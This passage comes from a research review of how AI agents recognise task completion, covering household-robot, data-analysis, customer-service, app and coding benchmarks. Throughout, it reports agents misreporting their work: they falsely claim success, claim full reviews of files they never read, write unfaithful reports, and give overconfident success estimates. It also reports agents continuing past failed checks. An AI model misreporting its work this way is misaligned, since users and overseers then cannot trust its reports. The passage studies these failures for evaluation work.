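| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | +4.0 | +1.4 | +4.1 | −5.0 |
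| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |

The signals raised B by 12 to 13 points for Gemini, Doubao and the two newer Qwen models, and by 3 points or less for the other six. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first four already based their reports on what they had achieved, so completing more tasks led to more correct reports. Better movement did not fix the reporting of the other six.

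That conclusion is stronger for some models than for others. MiMo-Embodied-7B reached the goal more often without any gain in B. InternVL's W did not rise, and something still blocked its path more than seven times per episode, down from about twelve. It still failed to report finished tasks, but it also still had many of its problems with movement, so the experiment doesn't separate the two problems well.

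Qwen3.6-27B gained more in B than in W, so some of the extra correct reports must have come from goals it was already reaching but not reporting. It may have had more steps left, or the signals may have helped it recognize completion. For example, an agent that tries to open a fridge and learns that it was close enough has a reason to think the fridge is now open. The signals were meant to help only with carrying out the task, but they probably also provided a little information about whether it was done.

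### Why B/W leaves out false completion

B/W leaves out the successes an agent loses by reporting too early. VIGIL ends the episode when the agent reports, so if the agent hasn't yet reached the goal, W is 0 and the episode drops out of the ratio. B/W therefore doesn't measure the share of its successes an agent keeps when it has to decide for itself that it is finished.

Ignoring changes to the goal state after the agent reaches it, the two scores are

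W = a × e and B = a × e × r,

so B/W = r. The persistence rate cancels out. Suppose that two agents could each reach a goal in 50 of 100 episodes if the evaluator decided when to stop:

| | Agent that misses completions | Agent that reports too early |
|---|---|---|
| Would reach the goal | 50 | 50 |
| Reports before reaching it | 0 | 30 |
| Goal true at the end (W) | 50 | 20 |
| Also reported correctly (B) | 40 | 20 |
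| B/W | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Conversion rate, q = B/a | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The second agent has no gap between W and B, but it loses 60% of its potential successes by stopping early. The first loses 20%. Multiplying an evaluator-ended success rate by B/W would give the right answer for the first agent, but more than twice the true rate for the second. Repeating this correction over several stages would compound the error.

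Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest real case in which early reports may have prevented successes. Its gap of 4.1 points is close to Doubao's 3.3, but it reported the task finished in 91.7% of the episodes in which the goal was not met. We don't know how many of those episodes would have succeeded without the early report, because VIGIL has no runs in which the simulator ignored the report and let the agent continue.

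In the feedback experiment, Claude took an average of 10.8 steps per episode with the extra signals, up from 6.8, and made false reports in 23 percentage points fewer episodes. Yet W rose by only 2.7 points, so most of the false reports that disappeared had apparently come in episodes that Claude would not have completed anyway. Its persistence rate may therefore be much higher than its false reports suggest, although it still made them in almost half of all episodes and might have completed some of those episodes if it had continued.

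B/W also leaves out some missed completions. For most VIGIL tasks, the simulator checks the goal only at the end, so W is 0 if an agent walks up to the right object, fails to notice that it has arrived and wanders off. W is also 0 if the agent never gets there, whereas oracle success would count only the first run as reaching the goal. The exception is finding an object that is out of view, where W stays at 1 once the object has appeared. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), which tested a navigation agent on six benchmarks, counts this kind of failure separately. The agent passed within 3 metres of the goal and then walked away in 172 of 1,800 trials, about a quarter of all failures.

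### Tasks that agents almost never complete

The gap between W and B can't be larger than W. If an agent never reaches the goal, the gap is zero, however poor its recognition would be. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0% on both measures on tasks where the agent had to deal with an obstacle first, so we can't tell from those scores whether it would recognize a completion.

B/W is hard to estimate from only a few completed tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 2 of the 125 obstacle tasks and reported both correctly, which gives B/W = 1. But an agent that recognizes only 22% of its completions would also get two out of two about 5% of the time. InternVL completed nine of the tasks that required finding and operating an object, and reported none correctly. That is better evidence of a reporting problem, though nine episodes still allow only a rough estimate.

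This complicates inability arguments, which concern tasks that the agent rarely or never completes. VIGIL's results suggest that measuring recognition on easier tasks may not be a reliable substitute. Qwen3.6-27B had a B/W of 0.88 for clicking on objects and 0.97 for walking up to them. When it had to walk up to an object and operate it, it reached the goal in 68 episodes but correctly reported completion in only 36 of them, a ratio of 0.53. The combined task also requires the agent to judge whether its action changed the object, which neither of the simpler tasks tests.

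### Robustness and untested models

The instructions warned agents not to claim success based on appearance alone. Chen and colleagues removed the warnings and reran 20 configurations of open-weight models. W changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and B by at most 4.8, and InternVL still ended about two thirds of its episodes without a report. When they repeated the original test on the same 20 configurations, B was within 1 point of the two-run average for 19 of them. They ran neither check on Gemini, GPT-5.4, Claude or Doubao, so the figures for those models come from single runs with one version of the instructions.

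Chen and colleagues caution that all the results come from one simulator and one way of controlling the agent. They have not shown that the same patterns would appear with physical robots or more realistic images. Requiring a report may cause some failures that would not occur if the agent only had to stop. The scores also measure what agents do at the end of an episode, not what they believe. Software tasks differ too, because an agent at a terminal usually sees an error message or a command's output, while the agents in VIGIL had to judge everything from pictures.

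The comparison does not include GPT-6 Astra, any Claude model newer than Sonnet 4 (May 2025), or any Gemini model newer than 3.1 Pro. Astra's navigation results suggest that a newer model could have a B/W close to 1 in the right harness and still fail some tasks by stopping too early. Testing this in VIGIL would require a second set of runs in which the agent's report does not end the episode.

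## Data-analysis agents deciding whether to go on to the next stage

The household agents in VIGIL had to recognize completion only once, at the end of the task, but an agent on a longer project has to judge after each stage whether the result is good enough to build on. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on this judgment in data-analysis projects. The agents went on to the next stage 92% of the time when the evidence supported doing so, but held back only 19% of the time when it did not.

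### Five stages and the checks between them

DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyze, improve and control, the stages of Lean Six Sigma, a method companies use to improve manufacturing and services. A team defines the problem and a target, measures current performance, analyzes the causes, tries an improvement and then monitors the process so that the improvement lasts. Many steps depend on an earlier check. For example, if inspectors can't agree on which parts are faulty, the team can't learn much about the factory from a count of faulty parts.

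The benchmark has 97 tasks built from 15 cases. Eight cases follow the steps of real improvement projects, and seven follow published quality standards. Each case is a flow chart in which the result of one analysis determines which analysis may come next. A program generates the data from a seed number, and changing the seed gives new data for the same flow chart. The program works out the correct route by comparing the results with fixed thresholds. For instance, a measuring instrument passes if it accounts for at most 30% of the variation in a test and can distinguish at least five levels.

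The agent gets a description of the business problem and a list of 50 analysis methods, the same for every task, but never sees the flow chart. It requests data one batch at a time from a program called the data steward, does its own calculations, and finishes by writing a log of its analyses and a report. At a decision point, it must rely on only the data it has requested and its own results. In 40 of the 49 tasks where the agent should stop early or change course, the steward will still release the data for the step the agent should not take.

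Nothing marks a decision point for the agent. The scorer infers each decision from the analyses in the log. GO means the next stage is justified, and NO-GO means the agent should stop the project or take another route. If a check fails and the agent still runs an analysis that the failure rules out, the scorer marks the agent wrong on that NO-GO decision, even if the report then disregards the result.

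### One decision point with two sets of data

At 40 decision points in DMAIC-Bench, which Peng and colleagues call matched forks, there is one version of the data for which GO is right and another for which NO-GO is right. An agent that always goes on, or always stops, therefore gets half of each pair wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle for tasks such as rebooking a flight, and the best of the 17 models tested got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. The halves of those pairs differ in the instruction, the tools or the state of the environment, whereas in DMAIC-Bench only the data differ, so the agent has to calculate something to tell the halves apart.

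One case concerns an electronics line where inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The line has to keep rejects at or below 2%. Two tasks from this case share the instruction, the methods, the flow chart and the order in which the steward releases data. They also begin the same way:

1. The agent measures how well the inspectors agree with an answer key. The measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lowest-scoring inspector must reach 0.60. In both tasks, this check fails.
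2. The agent finds out which kinds of fault the inspectors disagree about.
3. The factory has rewritten its inspection criteria, and the agent measures agreement again.

The third step leads to the matched fork, where the right decision differs between the two tasks. In the first task, the lowest kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.94. GO is right because the inspectors' decisions are now reliable, and the agent should chart the reject rate from lot to lot. In the second task, kappa rises only from 0.46 to 0.55. NO-GO is right because a chart of unreliable decisions would not show how the line is performing. The project should end with a report that inspection by eye isn't good enough.

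GPT-6 Astra took the correct route through the first task. In both tasks, it requested the lot records in the same turn as it calculated the second kappa, before it could have seen the result. In the second task, it then wrote that "the failed validation remains the decisive project finding", but still charted the lots, calculated how well the line met its target and compared two machines. Its report warned the factory not to certify the reject rate and labelled the later figures as descriptive. All 13 agents calculated the failing kappa correctly in the second task and went on to chart the lots.

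### GO and NO-GO accuracy

In its first attempt at the tasks, each agent faced 52 NO-GO and 146 GO decisions at the matched forks. The table shows the percentage of these decisions each agent got right, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the number of forks at which the agent was right for every set of data.

| Agent | NO-GO right | GO right | Both right, of 40 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
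| GPT-6 Astra | 23 (12–34) | 94 (88–99) | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 (10–33) | 94 (90–98) | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 (6–29) | 95 (89–100) | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 (7–32) | 93 (88–98) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 (10–33) | 90 (81–97) | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 (10–37) | 90 (84–96) | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 (9–33) | 96 (93–99) | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 (13–40) | 81 (72–89) | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 (5–30) | 96 (90–100) | 4 |
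| GLM-5.3 Flash | 17 (4–31) | 91 (84–98) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 (6–29) | 94 (85–100) | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 13 (2–25) | 93 (83–100) | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 10 (0–21) | 93 (83–100) | 0 |
| All 13 | 19 (8–30) | 92 (86–97) | |

The intervals are wide because the decisions come from only 15 cases, and decisions within a case resemble each other. The two pooled rates still differ by 73 percentage points (59–87).

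The agents went ahead at 92% of the forks where this was right and at about 81% of those where it was wrong, so the evidence changed how often they went ahead by only about 11 points. The 92% accuracy on GO decisions therefore does little to show that agents recognize when a stage is complete, since an agent that ran every analysis it could think of would also get most of these decisions right.

Two forks suggest that the agents were doing something like this. At these forks, the agent has tested an improvement and must go back if the test fails. When the test had failed, the agents were right in 25 of 26 decisions. But when it had succeeded, they still ran the analysis for going back in 23 of 39 decisions. They seem to have a habit of doing more analysis, whether it takes them forward or back.

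### Permission to stop

Agents may go on because they think an unfinished project will count as a failure. To test this, Peng and colleagues repeated all 97 tasks with an extra paragraph in the instruction. In it, they told agents that "stopping is a complete answer" when a check has failed, that going on would earn nothing, and that a short report would lose nothing.

GPT-6 Astra's NO-GO accuracy rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on all 248 GO decisions, matched and unmatched, fell from 82% to 67%. It correctly held back about 29 more times and correctly advanced nearly 40 fewer times. If an agent had to advance four times in a row and its errors were independent, this drop in GO accuracy would reduce its chance of getting all four decisions right from 45% to 20%.

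Most other agents lost little or nothing on GO decisions. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 27 points on NO-GO decisions with no change on GO (interval −7 to +5). DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 21 points on NO-GO decisions and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17, with GO losses of two or three points that could be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing on NO-GO decisions, and the other eight agents gained between 2 and 13 points. Astra was the only agent to get more than half of its NO-GO decisions right.

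Peng and colleagues then ran the agents that had changed most and least, Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times on 32 paired tasks with five instructions. One instruction stated the rules without mentioning permission, for example that a process must be stable before anyone estimates how well it meets its target. Another added a program that used the agent's declared values to report whether each check held. The table gives the percentages of NO-GO and GO decisions that were right, then the average number of forks, out of 16, where both decisions were right.

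| Instruction | Astra: NO-GO / GO | Astra: both | DeepSeek: NO-GO / GO | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 / 81 | 2.3 | 19 / 78 | 2.0 |
| Permission to stop | 70 / 70 | 10.0 | 19 / 79 | 1.7 |
| Permission, reworded | 70 / 73 | 10.0 | 28 / 82 | 4.7 |
| Rules stated | 33 / 40 | 6.0 | 44 / 77 | 6.3 |
| Rules and reminders | 47 / 50 | 8.0 | 49 / 81 | 7.0 |

Permission made Astra stop more often. It also raised the number of forks where Astra was right on both sides from about two to ten, so Astra was using the evidence better. Stating the rules had a worse effect on Astra, halving its GO accuracy. The same rules helped DeepSeek with almost no harm to its GO decisions. Evaluators can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

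The extra paragraph combined permission to stop with advice on when to stop and information about scoring, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) separates the first two by using one prompt that only tells the agent it may quit and another that specifies when it must. An agent given only permission can stop for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed. When they told Qwen3-8B that it could also answer from memory, it often gave up too soon. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

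For an argument that an agent is unable to do a dangerous task, the cases where it no longer advances matter more than the extra correct stops. Giving the agent permission to stop during a test may make it look less capable than it would under a different instruction.

### False and missed completions

Going on after a failed check resembles a false completion, because the agent treats a stage as good enough when it isn't. Holding back after a successful check resembles a missed completion. But neither error rate in DMAIC-Bench can be converted directly into a persistence rate, e, or a recognition rate, r.

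When a milestone is incomplete, the agent should usually keep working on it, but in 31 of the 97 tasks, a failed check means that the whole project should end. An agent might be reluctant to abandon a project but willing to keep repairing a broken installation. That reluctance can't fully explain the poor results, because agents also did badly on the 18 tasks where they should have changed course and carried on. Only 6 of 234 first attempts at these tasks followed the correct route. In 216, the agent calculated how well an unstable process met its target, although the instability made the answer meaningless.

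The persistence rate also covers only runs in which the agent would reach the milestone if it kept going. In the second circuit-board task, no further analysis could have made the inspectors reliable. Astra broke the rules by going on, but it did not lose a success that an evaluator could otherwise have counted. Using its NO-GO accuracy as e would therefore greatly exaggerate how much its errors reduce its chance of success in a task it could complete.

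Of the 548 wrong NO-GO decisions, 201 followed a diagnostic that the agent had calculated and reported correctly, so these errors did not involve a mistaken belief that the check had succeeded. In 174 of them, the failing result came before the forbidden analysis in the agent's log, but the agent may not have read the result first, because a single script can calculate both. Another 111 errors followed a wrong value, and 101 followed a value that would have justified going on. Better analysis might prevent these two kinds of error, which are closer to false completions, but it would not have helped in the 201 cases where the diagnostic was already correct.

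Agents that run an extra analysis also don't necessarily rely on it. Quality-control experts reviewed 40 NO-GO and 20 GO decisions by 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had made each one. They estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports for 47% of NO-GO decisions (31–61%). In the other NO-GO decisions, the agent left the invalid result out of its report, used an acceptable alternative or had stopped correctly. By the experts' standard, the agents got 50% of NO-GO and 75% of GO decisions right. This 25-point gap (6–42) is much smaller than the 73-point gap from automatic scoring of the same sample. The experts also disputed four of the 20 GO labels, including one in the first circuit-board task, where no lot exceeded the chart's limits but the experts saw a trend.

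The instruction gave agents a reason to do some of the extra work. In the circuit-board case, it included the questions of whether the reject rate had held steady and how it compared with the target, so an agent that charted the lots after the second check failed was answering a question it had been given. The permission paragraph removed this conflict, but only two of the 13 agents, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then stopped at the right point.

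GO errors also cover different failures, including holding back, taking the wrong branch and never running the check, so the GO error rate overstates how often agents missed a completion.

### When nobody asks for a decision

In an ordinary full run, nobody tells the agent that it has reached a decision point. The standard DMAIC-Bench instruction is fairly close to this, although it does tell agents that they must choose a route and that the scorer will check it. The other instructions make the decision point easier to notice, because an agent that has read that a failed check may end the project has a reason to look for a failed check.

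Peng and colleagues found how much such hints can matter when they ran 16 additional tasks on genetic data, with instructions that stated each rule and what a failed check would forbid. Three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 NO-GO decisions right. They did far better than on the industrial tasks, although the subject and the controls on data access also differed. When the instructions gave only the thresholds, the number right on the first attempt fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. It fell from four of six to none at one fork, where the agent had to notice that patients and healthy participants came from separate ancestral groups and could not be compared.

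Asking the agent for its judgment is even more misleading. Zhang and colleagues asked agents whether each search result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect the run. When the search tool was failing, the agents called 97–100% of its results useless. Yet five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching. After five useless results in a row, each of the five stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. An evaluator who had only asked for their judgments would have concluded that they knew when to give up on the tool.

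Zhang and colleagues showed agents running on three small models, at every step, how many results in a row they had judged useless, and asked them to weigh searching again against answering. The agents still did not use this count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B answered more questions correctly, but mainly because it stopped early whether or not the tool was failing.

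## False reports of success in customer-service and app tasks

If an agent tells a customer that it cancelled a flight but the airline's database shows no cancellation, the agent has failed the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing claims with records of this kind. Agents claimed success in 36% of their failed runs on a customer-service benchmark, and in 75.8% of one group of failed runs on a benchmark of personal apps. These percentages cover only failed runs, so the share of all runs that end in a false claim is lower.

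### How the benchmarks check the work

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes records through a fixed set of tools and has to follow the company's rules. In the airline and retail tasks, a program then compares the final database with the one that correct work would have produced. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer required information, such as a price (*Counsel*, 2026). In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and can, for example, turn off the phone's airplane mode. For these tasks, the program checks the result directly, such as whether the phone has service.

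The other benchmark, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The agent carries out requests by writing code that calls the apps' functions. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), tests check that the agent made the required changes and no others, and that its answer is right if the task asked for one. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that passes three of four checks still fails the task.

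Advani defines false success as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment, which in this report's terms is a false completion at the last milestone. To find cases in tau2-bench, Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person. Runs with only claims of success counted as false successes, those with only admissions counted as honest failures, and the rest counted as ambiguous. A human check of 200 runs confirmed 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures.

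In AppWorld, the agent can record "success" or "fail" in a status field when it finishes, so there is no need to search for phrases that report success. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them and studied the two that sometimes reported failure.

Neither method shows how badly a run failed. An agent may have made the refund it reported but got another part of the request wrong. Some failures may not be the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made critical errors at a rate of 12% in retail and 6% in telecom.

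### From a share of failures to a rate per run

Agents failed 393 of 1,797 airline runs, or 22%, and 45% of those failures were false successes. Multiplying these rates gives about 10 false successes per 100 runs.

| tau2-bench domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, % of failures | False successes, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 10 |
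| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 6 |

The AppWorld figure takes more care, because Advani also left out runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. The two remaining designs made 3,510 runs. In 1,042 of them, the agent gave no status. In 454 it reported failure, correctly every time. In the other 2,014 it reported success, and 1,425 of those reports were false. The same 1,425 runs give four different percentages, if we count the runs with no status as failures:

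| False successes as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the agent gave a status | 1,425 / 1,879 | 75.8% |
| All failures | 1,425 / 2,921 | 48.8% |
| All runs | 1,425 / 3,510 | 40.6% |
| Reports of success | 1,425 / 2,014 | 70.8% |

An evaluator who can see only the agent's report needs to know how often reports of success are false. They were false 71% of the time in AppWorld and about 7% of the time in tau2-bench, assuming that every successful tau2-bench run ended with such a report. Much of this difference arises because agents succeeded in only 17% of AppWorld runs, compared with 82% of tau2-bench runs. If an agent almost never completes a dangerous task, most of its reports of success on that task could be false, even if it rarely reports success.

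These counts only loosely bound the persistence rate, e. If all 1,425 runs would have succeeded had the agent kept going, e is 589 / (589 + 1,425), or 0.29. If none would have succeeded, because the agent had already paid the wrong person or would never have found its mistake, e could be as high as 1.

### Differences between models and domains

On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. The share was 30–35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and about 40–50% for the Gemini 3 models and GLM-5. In its false successes, Qwen tended to explain in its reasoning why the customer's request should have gone through, without checking whether it had. The AppWorld agents used much older models, with shares ranging from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These shares can't be used to rank the models by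 how often they mislead users, because that also depends on how often each model fails.

Telecom had only 15 false successes, and agents admitted 79% of their failures there. This may be because customers can tell the agent when their phone still has no signal. Advani offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain where customers can give this kind of feedback, and it also differs from the others in many ways.

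### Reading without changing anything

In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success tended to make different function calls from agents that admitted failure. Those that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data without changing anything, for example by listing Venmo transactions several times or looking up saved payment cards. Those that admitted failure had more often tried repeatedly to change something, for example by placing the same kind of Amazon order two or three times.

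An agent that only reads data hasn't necessarily made a false claim, because some AppWorld tasks only ask a question. Advani also compared failures only with other failures, so the pattern doesn't show how false successes differ from real ones. The pattern could be explained by error messages, since an agent gets one when its order fails but not when it counts the wrong songs. False successes made up 94.5% of these failures on Spotify tasks and 65.2% on Amazon tasks, which also fits this explanation.

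The share was also higher on easier tasks. It was 88.2% at the lowest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle one and 70.1% at the highest. Advani attributes this to agents claiming to have finished easy tasks after very little exploration. On those tasks, agents averaged 23 calls before a false success and 37 before an honest failure.

That explanation has two problems. On the hardest tasks, agents made more calls before a false success than before an honest failure (51 against 34), yet most of the failures were still false successes. And 23 calls may be enough for an easy task. *TabAgent* (2026) gives averages of 42.5 and 46.8 calls per task for AppWorld's two test sets, but these averages combine all the difficulty levels. A comparison with successful runs on the same easy tasks would settle the question. If those runs also took about 23 calls, the agents were not stopping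 early.

Visible errors may explain the trend just as well. On a hard task, an agent has more chances to hit an obstacle and realize that the task has gone wrong. It would usually fix a visible problem on an easy task, so most of the remaining failures are ones it didn't notice.

Despite this trend, false reports can be more common on hard tasks, because agents fail those more often. If agents failed 40% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, and always recorded a status, 35% of easy runs and 63% of hard runs would end in a false report of success.

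### False reports from newer models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 current models to review a set of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The experimenters counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

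The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs each, and the total for all 12.

| Model | Runs with unread files, % | False claims of a full review, % of those runs | False claims, % of all runs | Gap not mentioned, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64 | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 39 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58 | 34 | 22 |
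| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10 | 8 | 54 |
| All 12 | 68 | 53 | 36 | 19 |

When Claude Fable 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a full review more often than Sonnet 5 did. But it left files unread less often, so it made fewer false claims per run. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the experimenters had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary tasks, because Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to make thorough review difficult, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims.

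In real use, false claims often appear in reports that also describe work the agent did do. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from developers' conversations with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The 37% is not a rate of false success, because a single wrong number is enough for an otherwise accurate report to be counted. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user needed.

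Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong.

AI companies have also started to measure false reports of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of misleading final reports in coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the result is better evidence that Astra improved on Sol than of how often either model misleads users. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic also scores false completion claims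 in its system cards for Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model may pass on claims from agents working under it without checking them.

### Language models as judges of success

Many evaluators ask a language model to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

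| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | With the task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

No judge scored above 0.640 with any prompt, even when the specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. Advani attributes this to confident wording. Real and false successes both tend to end with a sentence like "your refund has been processed", so a judge that relies on that sentence can't tell them apart. In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success and left the actions unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases. So wording matters, but it can't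 be the whole problem, because removing the closing message helped four of the five judges only slightly.

The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against judges. The judges saw a list of the agent's function calls, and the best AUROC was 0.537. All 200 runs in this test were failures, half of which were false successes and half honest failures, so a judge that correctly and confidently answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5. Sonnet's score of 0.274 shows that it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures, but not how many of the false successes it accepted. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success, which may explain Sonnet's score.

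### Simple classifiers and a newer judge

Advani also trained classifiers, programs that learn which words and pairs of words are typical of false successes. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in their training data, they scored between 0.825 and 0.849. Part of that score may come from recognizing the domain. Telecom accounts for 44% of the real successes but 2% of the false ones, so a program that only recognized telecom conversations would score about 0.71. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the average score was between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge.

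On AppWorld, a classifier scored 0.953, but it too only had to separate failed runs that the agent reported as successes from failed runs that it reported as failures. The agent's status field already separates these perfectly. The test included no true reports of success, so it didn't measure how well the classifier distinguishes true reports from false ones, which is what an evaluator needs it to do.

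Advani reports that a classifier found 72% of false successes by flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs, while the best judge found 13%. The two figures come from different mixes of runs. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, or 5% of all its runs. If that was 72% of the total, about 7% of its runs were false successes. The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge's runs, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of them could have found only about 22% of the false successes. On the runs that the judges saw, the classifier scored 0.834 and the best judge 0.640, which is a fairer comparison if the classifier had not trained on those runs.

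A newer judge has done much better on a different task. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports of coding agents and the records of their work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures rose to 87% and 91% when they had it check each claim against the records, using a list of common kinds of false claim. Advani's judges were older models and had no such guidance, so the two results don't conflict. Yang and colleagues also left out claims that the records could not settle, which are the hardest for any judge.

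### When a model decides that a milestone is complete

In a stage trial, a judge's mistakes distort the measured success rate most when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent reaches a milestone in 2 of 100 trials and falsely claims to have reached it in another 40. If the judge accepts both real successes and half of the false claims, the measured success rate is 22%, which is 11 times the true rate. With two stages like this, the chained estimate would be 121 times too high.

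For an inability argument, rejecting real successes is more dangerous than accepting false ones, because it lowers the estimate. A strict judge can make this error, as when Yang and colleagues' detector flagged a true claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. If there are only two real successes in 100 trials, rejecting one halves the estimate.

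If the judge also decides when to stop the trial, a false positive ends a run that might have succeeded. The same happens when the agent can end the trial and declares the task done too early.

Using a model to measure recognition creates another problem. If the judge, like the user, accepts the agent's confident reports, it will miss many false completions, and the measured persistence rate will be too high. Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this by using a program to list the files the agent had opened. Their judge only had to compare that list with the agent's report.

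## Coding agents' estimates of whether their work succeeded

An agent that reports "done" doesn't reveal how sure it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that the work was correct. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of a set of coding tasks, but when the same model reviewed the finished work, it estimated a 77% chance of success on average. Its estimates were barely higher for correct work than for faulty work. This is a more serious problem than overconfidence for an agent that has to decide when to stop, because changing how high the estimate must be before it stops can't make the estimates better at separating correct work from faulty work.

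### Estimates before, during and after the work

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires agents to change real software projects and uses tests to check whether the changes work. The changes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

For each run, a second agent on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the files but not run the tests. Kaddour and colleagues asked for the estimate in four ways:

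- Before the work, the agent saw the task description and the unchanged code.
- During the work, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the task description and the finished change.
- In the bug-finding review, it saw the same material as after the work, but the prompt told it to look for flaws before giving an estimate.

The reviewer was therefore separate from the agent that did the work. It had access only to the result, not to which tests the agent ran or where it got stuck. The experiment measures how well a model can judge a piece of work, which is related to but not the same as the working agent's own estimate of success when it stops.

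### Calibration and discrimination

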